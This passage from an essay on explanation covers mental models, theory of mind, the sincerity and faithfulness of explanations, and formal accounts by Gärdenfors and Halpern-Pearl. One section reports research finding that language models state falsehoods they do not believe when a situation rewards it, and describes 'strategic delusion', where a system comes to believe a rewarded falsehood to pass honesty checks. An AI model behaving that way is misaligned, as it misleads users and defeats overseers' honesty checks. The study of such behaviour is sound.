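# Mental models as explanation: whether an explainer's beliefs are a faithful basis for explaining to others

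## Explainers, listeners and mental models

An explanation answers a question about why something happened or how something works. One common account in psychology and artificial intelligence research starts with the explainer, the person or system giving the explanation. The explainer has some understanding of the subject, judges what the listener already knows, and chooses words accordingly. (Research papers often call the listener the "explainee" and the thing explained the "explanandum".) On this account, an explanation depends partly on the explainer's beliefs about the subject and partly on beliefs about the listener, and mistakes in either can make it go wrong.

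Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, illustrate the account with a story about three housemates, Mary, Bob and Tom. While Tom is away on a business trip, Mary and Bob notice a hole in the roof and call a handyman. Before he can come, it rains overnight and the floor gets wet. Bob knows about the hole but missed the rain because his bedroom has no windows. Tom, who came home that night, noticed the rain but hasn't heard about the hole. Mary saw him come in, so she knows that he knows it rained. In the morning she explains the wet floor to each of them. She tells Bob that it rained during the night, and she tells Tom that she and Bob found a hole in the roof and that the handyman will come the next day.

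Neither remark gives the whole cause, since the floor gets wet only if it rains and the roof has a hole. All three housemates understand this, so each man needs only the half he is missing and would have learned nothing from the remark Mary made to the other. In the formal version of the story, too, whether a statement explains anything depends on what the listener already believed. As Shvo and colleagues point out, Mary's explanations are only as good as her understanding of what her housemates believe and how they will revise those beliefs when she speaks. She also has to be right about the cause.

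### Craik's small-scale models

The best-known psychological account of how people hold a cause in mind is that they carry working models of the world in their heads, although some philosophers deny that an explanation is a mental thing at all. The usual starting point for this account is *The Nature of Explanation*, a short book by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943). Craik began from the fact that thinking lets people predict. An engineer can conclude that a bridge will bear a train without first building the bridge and sending a train across. Craik divided this process into three steps. The engineer translates something in the world into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to further ones, and then "retranslates" the result, either by building the bridge to the design or just by recognising that what she predicted has happened. She reaches roughly the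 same result as she would have reached by trial.

Craik thought that some machines do the same thing, and one of his examples was the physicist Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. It consists of pulleys on levers and looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together oscillations of various frequencies, and the sum closely follows the rise and fall of the water at a given place. Craik generalised from such devices and defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates. He meant only that the model works in the same way as the process "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". A model is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. For example, shipbuilders designed the liner *Queen Mary* with the help of a model in a tank.

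Craik hypothesized that the nervous system works like this too. In his account, stimulation of the sense organs produces neural patterns that represent outside events, the patterns interact, and the result drives the muscles. An organism with a small-scale model of its surroundings and its own possible actions can try out alternatives in advance and react to a danger before it arrives. Craik admitted that the physiological evidence for this was scanty.

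A mental model is an internal representation whose parts are related in the same way as the parts of the thing it represents, so a person can use it to predict and explain. Mary's model has a roof, a hole, rain above and a floor below. She can imagine the rain falling and predict a wet floor, or imagine the roof without the hole and predict a dry one.

Craik warned that any working model is a kind of analogy and, because it differs from the thing it imitates, is "bound somewhere to break down", either by having properties the original lacks or by lacking some the original has. His example is someone who tries to find out whether the whole numbers go on for ever by piling up bricks. The pile is a good model of counting until the bricks fall over or run out, or the experimenter dies. Craik's qualification about "the aspects under consideration" is therefore important. A model that works well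 for one question may be worthless for the next, and its holder cannot tell from its past successes where it will fail.

A further difficulty is that explaining requires more of a model than predicting does, as Kelvin's tide-predicting machine illustrates. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, remark that the machine has no structural resemblance to the earth, the moon and the tides, and they take Craik's models to share only inputs and outputs with the things they simulate. That seems a little unfair to Craik, who wrote that the machine works in the same way as the tide in certain essential respects. But someone who had studied only the pulleys could predict the time of high water without knowing why the water rises. Correct predictions are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than they seem.

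Craik believed that people reason by verbal rules. In his 1983 book *Mental Models*, Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people use mental models for reasoning as well. They build a model of the situation that the premises describe and draw the conclusions that hold in it. Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited a collection with the same title that year. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note that its chapters deal with particular physical subjects such as heat, electricity and falling objects.

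Research in the tradition of Gentner and Stevens has found many mental models that are wrong but in daily use. *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) describes a study of home heating by the anthropologist Willett Kempton. Some of the people he interviewed thought of the thermostat as something like a car's accelerator, with a higher setting making the furnace work harder. In most household systems, the furnace runs at a constant rate and the thermostat only sets the target temperature. Kempton then examined records of thermostat settings from real houses and found patterns that fit both ideas. Some families changed the setting twice a day, while others adjusted it constantly and sometimes pushed it extremely high, which wastes a lot of fuel. People who do this act on the accelerator model when they set the thermostat, not only when they describe it to a researcher. They could also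 explain their heating to a neighbour sensibly and confidently, and the neighbour would come away with a false idea of how the furnace works.

Gentner adds that people often cannot put everything they know into words, so researchers check interviews against other evidence, such as response times and the particular errors people make. An explainer's words may therefore be a poor record of her mental model, even when she is doing her best.

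### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Mary also has beliefs about Bob and Tom. The ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to oneself and others is called theory of mind. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others is a way to predict what those others will do.

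Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah four short films of a man trying to get bananas that were out of his reach. After each film she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on the problem in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks off a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff favoured the reading that Sarah understood what the man wanted, but they granted that this first experiment could not rule out other readings, for instance that she was completing a sequence of events familiar from her own life. They also set aside whether a chimpanzee's attributions are accurate or complete, so a person can have a theory of mind in their sense and still be wrong about other minds much of the time.

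Mary is trying to get Bob's epistemic state right, which means everything he believes and how he would change those beliefs on being told something new. The definition includes how beliefs change because two listeners with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same explanation. Suppose one Bob trusts what Mary tells him, while another, who believes all the same things, tends to dismiss what she says without ever having considered whether she is reliable. When she tells them that it rained, the first understands why the floor is wet and the second looks for another cause. Shvo and colleagues leave open what an epistemic state consists of. A human brain, a computer program or a neural network could each realise one, so their account covers artificial explainers and listeners as well as human ones.

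Ground truth is how the thing being explained really is or works, whatever anyone believes. In the story, the ground truth is that rain came in through the hole. An epistemic state may not match the ground truth. The logic that Shvo and colleagues build gives objective truth values only to statements about what agents believe, so it can show whether Mary thinks it rained but not whether it did.

### Accurate, sincere, adequate, faithful

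Mary's explanations succeed, but they might have failed in several ways, and ordinary words like "honest" and "correct" tend to blur them together.

A belief or mental model is *accurate* when it matches the ground truth. If a pipe had burst in the night and the rain had missed the hole, Mary's belief about the floor would be inaccurate, even if she had good reasons for it.

An explanation is *sincere*, or "subjectively truthful" in Shvo and colleagues' phrase, when the explainer believes it. In their example, Mary tells Bob that Tom poured water all over the floor. This would account for the water, and Bob might well accept it, but Mary does not believe it. Sincerity depends only on what she believes, so it can be judged without knowing how the water got there.

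An explainer's beliefs about a listener are *adequate* when they correctly pick out which statements would explain the matter to that listener. If Mary mixed Bob up with Tom, she would tell Bob about the hole, and he would still not know why the floor was wet, even if her beliefs about the weather and the roof were correct.

An explanation is *faithful* when it matches what really produced the thing explained. In the burst pipe example, if it did rain that night but the hole in the roof is over another room, "It rained" is true but doesn't faithfully explain this wet floor. When explainers account for their own decisions, a faithful explanation matches the process that produced the decision. If Bob later asks Mary why she never mentioned the hole to him that morning, and she answers that he already knew about it when in fact she had forgotten, her answer is unfaithful, and she may not realise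 it.

When the cause lies outside the explainer, faithfulness follows from two of the other properties, accuracy and sincerity. Someone who has an accurate belief about what caused the wet floor, and sincerely reports it, has given a faithful explanation. The same holds in principle for self-explanation, but it is reasonable to doubt whether the explainer has an accurate belief to report.

Researchers who study AI systems draw a similar distinction between accuracy and sincerity, and usually call sincerity "honesty". Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure a language model's accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the ground truth, and its honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs. They count an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently to neutral questions, when nothing is pushing it to lie. They then put the model in a situation that rewards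 a false statement and see whether the answer changes. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). These models are old, and the correlations may not hold for their successors, but the results show that accuracy and honesty are separate quantities.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system honest if it believes what it says and truthful if what it says is true. A system that is rewarded for stating a falsehood but must also pass an honesty check can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, an idea loosely related to Craik's. They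 prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, an agent can report its beliefs perfectly and still say something false.

A system could pass all of these tests and still tell Bob about the hole. The tests check statements against beliefs and against the world, but they leave out the listener and don't show whether a true statement names what actually caused the thing being explained. Mary believes that rain came through the roof and that Bob slept through it. Which of the four properties (accurate, sincere, adequate and faithful) does holding those beliefs guarantee?

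## Whether an explanation is a state of mind, a text or a fact

How much Mary's beliefs guarantee depends partly on what an explanation is. It could be a text, such as a note on the kitchen table saying why the floor is wet, or the facts themselves, here the rain and the hole. It could also be a state of mind, which Bob has once he understands how the water got in, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If the explanation is the rain and the hole, Mary can only report it, and if she reports something else she hasn't given an explanation, but if it is something in her head, she can have a real explanation that is wrong. Most philosophers of science since the middle of the twentieth century have rejected the idea that explanations are states of mind, but their reasons are weaker than the size of the majority suggests.

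### Arguments, causes and intelligible events

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation is an argument which shows that the event was to be expected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* sets out the form. The premises state some initial conditions and at least one law, and the conclusion is the event. For Mary's floor, the argument might run:

- Condition: It rained on a roof with a hole in it.
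- Law: Whenever it rains on a roof with a hole in it, the floor below gets wet.
- Conclusion: The floor below got wet.

Hempel called arguments of this kind "deductive-nomological" ("nomological" means concerning laws), and he allowed a weaker kind in which the law is only statistical. A good explanation needs true premises, but he sometimes called an argument with the right form and false premises a potential explanation. Either way, the explanation is a set of sentences, whether or not anyone reads them.

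The best-known problem with Hempel's account is that many arguments fit its form but explain nothing. If a storm is approaching whenever a barometer falls rapidly, and the barometer is falling rapidly, then a storm is approaching. This argument predicts the storm, but the barometer doesn't explain it. Wesley Salmon gave the example of Butch, a man who takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so Butch doesn't, but the pills aren't the reason. Hempel answered that such cases raise only practical questions about which explanations are useful. Few of his successors accepted this, because the arguments seem to leave out the cause.

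Salmon came to think that the explanation is the cause itself. On this view, which philosophers call the ontic conception, explanations of natural events "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Salmon also allowed a looser usage, in which an explanation is a set of sentences reporting the facts.

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, defends the ontic conception with the example of Jon, a neuroscience teacher who explains the action potential, the electrical pulse in a nerve cell, to his class. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a well-known set of equations, also explains it, and so does the representation in Jon's mind, though that use of the word is somewhat strained. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains it too, whether or not anyone teaches, reads or thinks about it. Craver says that without this last sense of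 the word, it would be hard to understand the ordinary remark that some phenomena have explanations nobody has found.

Craver's main argument is that lectures, equations and mental models must all be judged as explanations by the facts that produce the thing explained. Scientists once thought that emotional stress caused gastric ulcers, and they now know that a bacterium does. Both theories describe a way ulcers might arise, but only the bacterial theory describes how they do. That difference depends on what happens in the stomach, and comparing how well the theories read or how easily people grasp them wouldn't reveal it. A model must also do more than be true, because a true model may only describe or predict, like the barometer.

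The psychological conception has had fewer defenders. *Intelligibility and the CAPE* (Waskan, 2011) proposes that, in one sense of the word, an explanation is a mental event in which someone comes to understand how or why something happened, or at least how it could have happened. Waskan's account of this mental event is related to Craik's idea of small-scale models.

People can have this state without being able to produce the text, which is some evidence that the two are distinct. Keil and Wilson (2000), in *Explanation and Cognition*, observe that an adult can follow a complicated explanation, feel sure she knows how the thing works, and then find that she can't repeat the explanation. Forgetting does not seem to be the whole reason, because she may easily pick out the right explanation from several similar ones. Keil and Wilson also describe studies in which young children, and some apes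 trained in language, saw a whole apple and then an apple cut in half, and chose a knife rather than a hammer to go with the change. They may simply have associated knives with cut apples. If they did more than that, they had some of the understanding an explanation gives without being able to put it into words.

### Explanations nobody grasps, and insight with nothing behind it

The standard case against the psychological conception is that explanations and feelings of insight come apart in both directions.

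According to this argument, some explanations give nobody any insight. Early versions concerned feelings of familiarity or empathy. Newton's law of gravitation explained a great deal even though it was utterly unfamiliar when he introduced it, and a historian can explain the acts of a paranoiac with whom hardly anyone can empathise. Later critics used complex examples. The philosopher J. D. Trout used a passage about how a species formed, and Craver, in an earlier book, used a computer simulation of the human nervous system. Both philosophers counted their examples as explanations, even though each contains too much for human memory and attention to give anyone an "aha" moment.

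People can also have the feeling of understanding when there is no explanation. Craver imagines that Jon tells his class that action potentials come from black holes inside the cell. The students understand the lecture and repeat it in the exam. Craver says that people with such a theory have only the illusion of understanding. He is less consistent about Jon, first calling the lecture a false explanation that Jon has successfully delivered, then saying a few pages later that Jon has not explained the action potential to the students at all. Both descriptions are natural English, which suggests that "explanation" has more than one meaning.

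In the longer summary of his argument, Waskan's first reply is that the critics equivocate. The simulation of the nervous system is an explanation if "explanation" means a description, and it gives nobody any insight. This shows only that descriptions are not insights, and nobody claimed they were. Similarly, undiscovered causes are explanations in the ontic sense, but their existence leaves open whether "explanation" also has a psychological sense.

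In his second reply, he concedes that feelings of insight, confidence or satisfaction are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation in any sense of the word. But finding something intelligible is not a feeling. A plumber who traces her hundredth leak may feel nothing and still understand exactly how the water got out.

In 1948 Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued against requiring an explanation to provide understanding. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018) summarise their argument, a dilemma, in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*. If understanding is a subjective feeling of familiarity, it has no place in a theory of science. If it is objective, it is just knowing a deductive-nomological explanation, so requiring it adds nothing. The second half of the dilemma depends on Hempel's own theory of explanation being right. Someone who has learned the law that storms follow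 falling barometers knows an argument of the required form and still doesn't understand why the storm occurred, so understanding must be something else.

Waskan's replies show that the standard arguments fail, but not that the psychological sense of "explanation" is the important one. Craver can accept that "explanation" is ambiguous, since his own list of senses includes a cognitive one. He claims that the facts set the standard for explanations in the other senses. Waskan suggests that the other two concepts of explanation may have come from finding things intelligible. Both could be right, because Craver's claim is about how to judge explanations and Waskan's is about the history of the idea.

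Other philosophers doubt that the uses of a word can settle the matter. Fensholt argues that Craver's appeal to the senses of "explain" gives the ontic conception no support. Hochstein (2023), in *Dimensions of explanation*, thinks it is a mistake to separate the senses at all. In his example, the molecules in a pot of boiling water somehow produce the change from liquid to gas, but pointing at the pot does not explain the change. Physicists can model it only by treating the water as infinitely large. Hochstein quotes William Bechtel's remark that "mechanisms do not explain themselves", and concludes that every scientific explanation has a communicative, a representational and an ontic side. A talk abstract, *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), departs further from Craver and holds that scientists, in the first instance, explain a particular representation of the phenomenon.

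### Asking people what counts

The argument from incomprehensible simulations relies on philosophers' judgment that such simulations are explanations. In *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, including Waskan, asked whether other people share that judgment. They expected people to count a text or simulation as an explanation only if it could make an event intelligible, even if it never does so for anyone. They compared this to a liquid that can dissolve salt, which is a solvent even if nobody ever puts salt in it. They also expected people to accept an inaccurate explanation if it described a way the event could have happened.

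They recruited 297 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and dropped 38 who had already taken part, leaving 259. Each person read three short stories about a scientist's work on the origin of life, of colour experiences or of gamma-ray bursts. In one story, a Dr Nikro posts calculations on his rarely visited web page showing how certain brain cells produce experiences of colour. Some versions said that his account was correct, others that it was possibly correct, and others that it described a way this could happen but eventually proved false. In further stories, the text or simulation was too complex or too exotic for human beings, or anyone at all, to understand. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the text or simulation constituted an explanation, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

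Braverman and colleagues discarded answers from people who failed the comprehension questions, and split the rest by whether the participant had taken at least five college science courses. The mean ratings follow, with the number of responses in brackets.

| What the story said about the text or simulation | Five or more courses | Fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.77 (26) | 1.29 (37) |
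| Possibly accurate | 0.97 (32) | 1.31 (58) |
| Possible, but proved false | 0.09 (22) | −0.14 (51) |
| Intelligible only to beings with better memory and attention | 0.29 (28) | 0.35 (57) |
| Intelligible only to beings who can think in extra dimensions | −0.36 (28) | −0.24 (62) |
| Text too complex for anyone | −0.73 (22) | −0.71 (21) |
| Text too exotic for anyone | −1.10 (30) | −0.86 (71) |
| Simulation too complex for anyone | −0.37 (27) | −0.61 (59) |

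The paper mentions nine types of story but gives results for only these eight. The responses add up to 631, not the 683 it says were analysed, and it doesn't explain the difference.

People with little science training rated all three kinds of unintelligible account significantly lower than the accurate one. Among those with more training, only the drop for the exotic text was significant. Braverman and colleagues made 18 comparisons, so they set a strict threshold (p < 0.0027) to avoid false positives, and the drop for the over-complex text in this group narrowly missed it (p = 0.004).

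Only the group with less science rated the false account significantly lower than the accurate one. The other group rated the accurate account 0.68 points higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.222). Braverman and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that practising scientists do not require accuracy.

The null result among the science-trained participants is very weak evidence that falsity made no difference to them. With 26 responses on one side and 22 on the other, the published figures give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −0.4 to 1.8 points, which easily includes the other group's gap of 1.43. Had the science-trained participants shown exactly that gap, it would still have missed the threshold. Braverman and colleagues say that the clear effect in the less trained group eases their worry about the null result, since it shows that the stories could produce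 a difference. But that group gave 88 responses to the two stories, compared with 48 from the science-trained group. Braverman and colleagues also do not test whether falsity mattered less to one group than to the other. A rough calculation from their means puts the difference between the two gaps at 0.75 points with a standard error of 0.66, which could easily be chance.

The ratings support the same conclusion. The trained group's mean rating for a false account was 0.09, almost exactly neutral, but people who considered falsified theories to be explanations would presumably have agreed that they were. Braverman and colleagues also acknowledge that taking five college courses does not make someone a scientist.

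The comparison between accurate and possibly accurate accounts helps them more. The less trained group rated the two almost identically, with larger numbers, so people seem willing to call something an explanation before they know whether it is true. But this doesn't show that they would still call it one after it turned out to be false.

### Whose understanding matters

Waskan, Harmon and colleagues (2014), in *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications*, followed this with a more thorough set of experiments on intelligibility, which Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo describe. In the first experiment, a scientist produces a model of what causes gamma-ray bursts in a distant galaxy. In one version, the model enables the scientist to understand the cause. In another, nobody understands it yet, but a competent scientist who examined the model could. In the last,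 the model is too complex for anyone to understand, but it has other virtues such as predictive power. Participants agreed more strongly that the model was an explanation when someone actually understood the cause through it than in either of the other versions.

Later experiments asked the question less directly. Participants read a story that never called the model an explanation, then judged which of several claims were likely to be true, including the claim that the model provided an explanation. Laypeople and scientists both endorsed this claim most often when someone had understood the model. This result is stronger than the one Braverman and colleagues expected, and it fits badly with their comparison to a solvent. Apparently, a model provides an explanation only if someone has actually used it to make sense of an event.

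Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo point out another possible reading. In one story the scientist, Dr Brown, finally succeeds because he detects large-scale patterns in his simulations. Participants may have thought that those patterns made the model an explanation, and taken his understanding only as a sign that the patterns existed.

Their own experiments use a simpler case. A company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase production, and therefore carbon emissions, and so harm the environment. His description is the same in every version, and both men are always confident that emissions will rise. What changes is whether each of them understands why harm will follow. On a scale from 1 to 7, 382 participants rated whether the vice-president had offered an explanation:

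| | Chairman understands | Chairman does not |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president understands | 5.70 | 4.78 |
| Vice-president does not | 3.93 | 3.08 |

The explainer's understanding and the listener's both raised the ratings, but the explainer's raised them more. This surprised Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, because philosophers who tie explanation to understanding have usually meant the audience's understanding. Participants were lukewarm about a vice-president who did not understand his own words, even when the chairman understood the matter afterwards. Some participants may have assumed that a vice-president who understood the matter said a little more than the story reported, and that assumption could have affected their ratings.

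The environment was harmed as predicted in every version, so the study shows nothing about how people classify a false explanation. The experiments on gamma-ray bursts, as Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo describe them, were also about understanding. The claim that accuracy is unnecessary still depends on the 48 responses from Braverman and colleagues' science-trained group.

Craver would not change his view because of these numbers. He grants that people often accept explanations they should reject, and he thinks a theory of good explanation need not accommodate those judgments any more than other mistakes. This is a fair point about standards, but it is less fair when the evidence against the psychological conception is itself a judgment about what to call a computer simulation, because anyone who discounts ordinary usage should discount philosophers' usage too.

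### Ptolemy and the unreadable simulation

The three conceptions differ most clearly over a false account that people understood and one that might be true but that nobody can understand.

Seen from the earth, the planets usually drift eastward against the stars, but now and then a planet stops, goes backwards for some weeks and resumes its course. In the second century, the astronomer Ptolemy placed the earth at rest near the centre. In his model, each planet moved on a small circle, and the centre of that circle travelled round the earth on a larger one. When the planet swung through the near side of its small circle, it appeared to go backwards. In fact the earth and the other planets go round the sun at different speeds, and a planet appears to go backwards when the earth overtakes it or it overtakes the earth.

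On the ontic conception, the explanation of the backward motion was always the movement of the planets round the sun. Ptolemy didn't have that explanation, only a model of how the motion might have come about. On Hempel's conception, he had a potential explanation if his rules for the circles count as laws, because the positions of the planets follow from his premises, but he did not have a true one. On the psychological conception, Ptolemy and his readers had an explanation, because they could see how such motion could arise and work out what else would follow. Braverman and colleagues mention Ptolemy as the kind of case their false-account stories were meant to resemble. The near-neutral ratings suggest that people without a philosophical theory are unsure what to say about such a case.

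Suppose someone builds a complete and accurate simulation of a human brain, but it is too intricate for anyone to follow why it does what it does. On the ontic conception, the explanation of a person's behaviour is the activity in her brain, and the simulation represents it correctly. For a Hempelian, the simulation explains her behaviour if its equations and starting conditions entail what she does, however long the derivation is. On the psychological conception, nobody has an explanation yet. Braverman and colleagues' weaker requirement would count the simulation as an explanation if somebody could make sense of it, perhaps a being with a much larger memory.

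The psychological verdict on the simulation is more useful to anyone who wants to know why the person acted as she did, because a researcher can run the simulation to predict her next move but learns nothing else from it. The ontic verdict on Ptolemy is just as hard to give up, because his readers wanted to know why the planets go backwards, and his answer, though intelligible, was not the real reason.

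These verdicts are compatible if the psychological conception is about what an explainer has and the ontic conception gives the standard for judging whether it is right. Whether an explanation is faithful is then a separate question from whether someone has one. Craverregards an explanation that misidentifies the cause as a failed attempt at explanation, while for Waskan it can be complete in the psychological sense and still be unfaithful. If a pipe burst in the night and Mary believes that rain came through the hole, the wet floor is as intelligible to her as it would be if she were right, so examining the explanation she has in mind would not reveal the mistake.

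Waskan accepts that finding an event intelligible sometimes produces unjustified confidence. He compares this state to a base camp, from which a person can at least begin the climb. Mary's belief about the rain is useful in this way because she can use it to decide where to look. If she looks at the ceiling under the hole and finds it dry, she learns that her explanation was wrong.

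## Explanation relative to what the listener already believes

Each of Mary's remarks about the wet floor explained it to one housemate but would not have helped the other. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define this difference precisely by treating explanation as a relation between a statement, a fact and one person's beliefs. Their definitions differ on whether the person must already believe the fact and whether the statement must name a cause.

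### Making the fact less surprising

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors observed that people don't usually ask for an explanation of something they expected. So in his 1988 book *Knowledge in Flux*, he proposed that an explanation is information that would have made the fact less surprising. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, set out his definition and criticise it at length.

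By the time anyone asks why, he already knows the fact. Once Bob has seen the puddle, he gives the wet floor a probability of 1, and nothing Mary says can raise that. Gärdenfors therefore considered what the listener would believe if he did not know the fact but kept as many of his other beliefs as possible. The name for this step is contraction. Write P for the probabilities the listener gives things now, and P⁻ for those he would give after the contraction. Then X explains E to him if

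P⁻(E | X) > P⁻(E) and P(X) < 1.

P⁻(E | X) is the probability of E given that X is true. To explain E, X must make E more likely, and the listener must not already be certain of X.

Suppose that before seeing the floor, Bob would have put the chance of rain that night at 20%. He knows about the hole, so he is sure that rain would wet the floor. Without rain, there is a 1% chance that someone spilled something. His contracted probability for the wet floor is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. "It rained" raises this to 1, so it explains the floor to him. "There is a hole in the roof" doesn't, because he is already certain of it.

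Tom knows that it rained, but he would have put the chance of a hole at only 2%. His contracted probability is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298. For him, the hole raises the probability to 1 and the rain does not change it.

Gärdenfors measured the power of an explanation by how much it adds to the probability of what is being explained, which gives 0.79 for Bob and 0.97 for Tom. Chajewska and Halpern prefer to divide the new probability by the old one. They point out that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.01 is far more significant than a rise from 0.500001 to 0.51, although the difference is the same. By their measure, Mary's remark to Bob has a power of about 5 and her remark to Tom about 34, which better reflects how much stranger the wet floor was to Tom.

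Gärdenfors also allowed explanations to include general information. His example is a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after many years of working in asbestos manufacturing. A close friend probably knows about the job, so the friend needs to hear that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer (the example's figure). Someone who knows about the asbestos risk but not about Mr Johansson needs to hear about his job, and someone who knows neither needs to hear both.

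The definition counts far too many statements as explanations. "The floor is wet and Mary's train was late" satisfies Gärdenfors's two inequalities, so it counts as explaining the wet floor to Bob. He isn't certain of the statement, because he doesn't know about the train, but if it is true then the floor is certainly wet. The statement therefore raises the probability of a wet floor to 1, and no real cause can raise it higher. Adding an irrelevant fact doesn't make an explanation worse either, so "It rained and Mary's train was late" is exactly as good an explanation as "It rained".

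A more serious problem is that X can make E more likely without causing it. In Chajewska and Halpern's example, a doctor tells Bob that David has a certain disease, and Bob asks why David has it. The answer "because he has this symptom" would satisfy the definition, since people with the symptom are more likely to have the disease, but Bob would not accept it. Butch, the man on birth control pills, is a counterexample here, as he was for Hempel. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) note in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* that his taking the pills could make his not being pregnant less surprising to someone who didn't know that men can't get pregnant.

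Gärdenfors knew about such cases and called them explanations that are not causal. Chajewska and Halpern reply that all explanations are causal, and that the symptom only seems to explain something because it answers a different question. If Bob had asked why the doctor *believes* that David has the disease, the symptom would have been a good answer, because seeing it caused the belief. In the same way, wet grass can explain why someone believes it rained, but not why it rained. An explainer who confuses these two questions can give a listener good reasons to believe a fact without explaining why it is true.

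### Naming a cause the listener did not know

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, also define explanation relative to someone's beliefs, but they use causation instead of a rise in probability. They represent the listener's uncertainty as a set K of situations, all the ways things might have been as far as he knows. Each situation specifies which possible causes were present and what they led to.

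They test whether something is a cause by imagining that it was absent. If Mary imagines the roof without the hole, the floor stays dry, so the hole is a cause. When two causes were each enough on their own, removing one changes nothing, so the test also lets her imagine that the other was absent. They define a "sufficient cause" as a cause that may include irrelevant extras. If a man's dropping a lit match is a cause of a fire, then his dropping the match and sneezing is a sufficient cause of it.

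A statement X explains a fact relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- **EX1.** The fact holds in every situation in K, so the listener already takes it as established.
- **EX2.** In every situation in K in which X is true, X is a sufficient cause of the fact.
- **EX3.** X contains nothing unnecessary, which means that no part of X would satisfy EX2 by itself.
- **EX4.** X is false in at least one situation in K and true in at least one other, so the listener neither knows it nor has ruled it out.

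In one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and the forest burns down only if both do. Suppose the listener knows that both matches were needed and that nothing else could have started the fire. Then K contains a single situation, in which both men dropped a match. The listener already knows why the forest burned, so nothing satisfies EX4 and there is no explanation for him.

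Now suppose that he thinks lightning may have been responsible. His K might contain these situations:

| First arsonist | Second arsonist | Lightning | What burned the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped a match | Did not | Yes | Lightning |
| Did not | Dropped a match | Yes | Lightning |
| Dropped a match | Dropped a match | No | The two matches |

"The first arsonist dropped a match" fails EX2 because it is true in the top row, where his match would have gone out and lightning burned the forest. The same goes for the second arsonist. "Both of them dropped a match" is true only in the bottom row, where it is the cause, so it passes all four conditions. This fits how people react, since someone told about only one arsonist would ask who his accomplice was. If a single match had been enough to burn the forest, naming either man would have explained the fire.

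What explains an event also depends on how the listener describes it. In another of their examples, it rains heavily in April, there are electrical storms in May and June, and the forest burns in June. Without the April rain, the forest would have burned in May. The rain can explain why there was a fire in June, but not why there was a fire at all, because the storms would have started one anyway. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) includes such comparisons in its definition of explanation, which uses the causes of one outcome rather than another.

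Halpern and Pearl are stricter than Gärdenfors about incomplete answers. Suppose someone explains Victoria's tan by saying that she took a holiday in the Canary Islands. Gärdenfors accepts this explanation. For Halpern and Pearl, it fails EX2 if the listener thinks it possible that the islands were cloudy and that she got her tan at a salon. They call it a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that the holiday caused the tan, given that she took it. If the listener thinks it 90% likely that the sun shone, the goodness is 0.9.

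Some facts have no complete explanation relative to a given listener. Halpern and Pearl describe a television with sound but no picture. The only cause the owner knows of is a faulty picture tube, but he also knows that the picture sometimes disappears for no reason he can find. "The tube is faulty" is then at best a partial explanation. If he names the unknown cause and adds it to his list of things that can happen, he can cite it to explain the blank screen, even though he has learned nothing about televisions. Halpern and Pearl remark that people have used gods in this way to explain otherwise inexplicable events, and that doctors give names to clusters of symptoms.

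None of the four conditions requires X to be true. If a pipe burst in the night while the sky was clear, "It rained" could still meet all four relative to what Bob thinks possible. Halpern and Pearl note this and say that a truth requirement can easily be added. It would have to be added separately because K describes only the listener, and an explainer who knew everything in K could still give Bob an unfaithful explanation.

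### Counterexamples to the four conditions

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard think that Halpern and Pearl's conditions are too strict, but they have published two different lists of the faulty ones. In their poster, *Toward a formal pragmatics of explanation*, they keep EX2 as the plain requirement that an explanation should cite a cause, and claim that empirically EX1, EX3 and EX4 "all admit of counterexamples". In the full paper, they accept EX1 and reject EX2, EX3 and EX4. They describe counterexamples only in the paper. These are invented stories, supported in places by experiments on how people choose and interpret explanations.

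Their counterexample to EX2 is a thatched house that catches fire during a drought. A neighbour knows about the thatch and the drought, but he doesn't know whether fires come from thatch, drought, either, or only both together. If in fact only the thatch matters, "because the roof was thatched" seems to be the only good answer. But the neighbour thinks it possible that only drought matters, in which case the thatch is not a cause, so the answer fails EX2.

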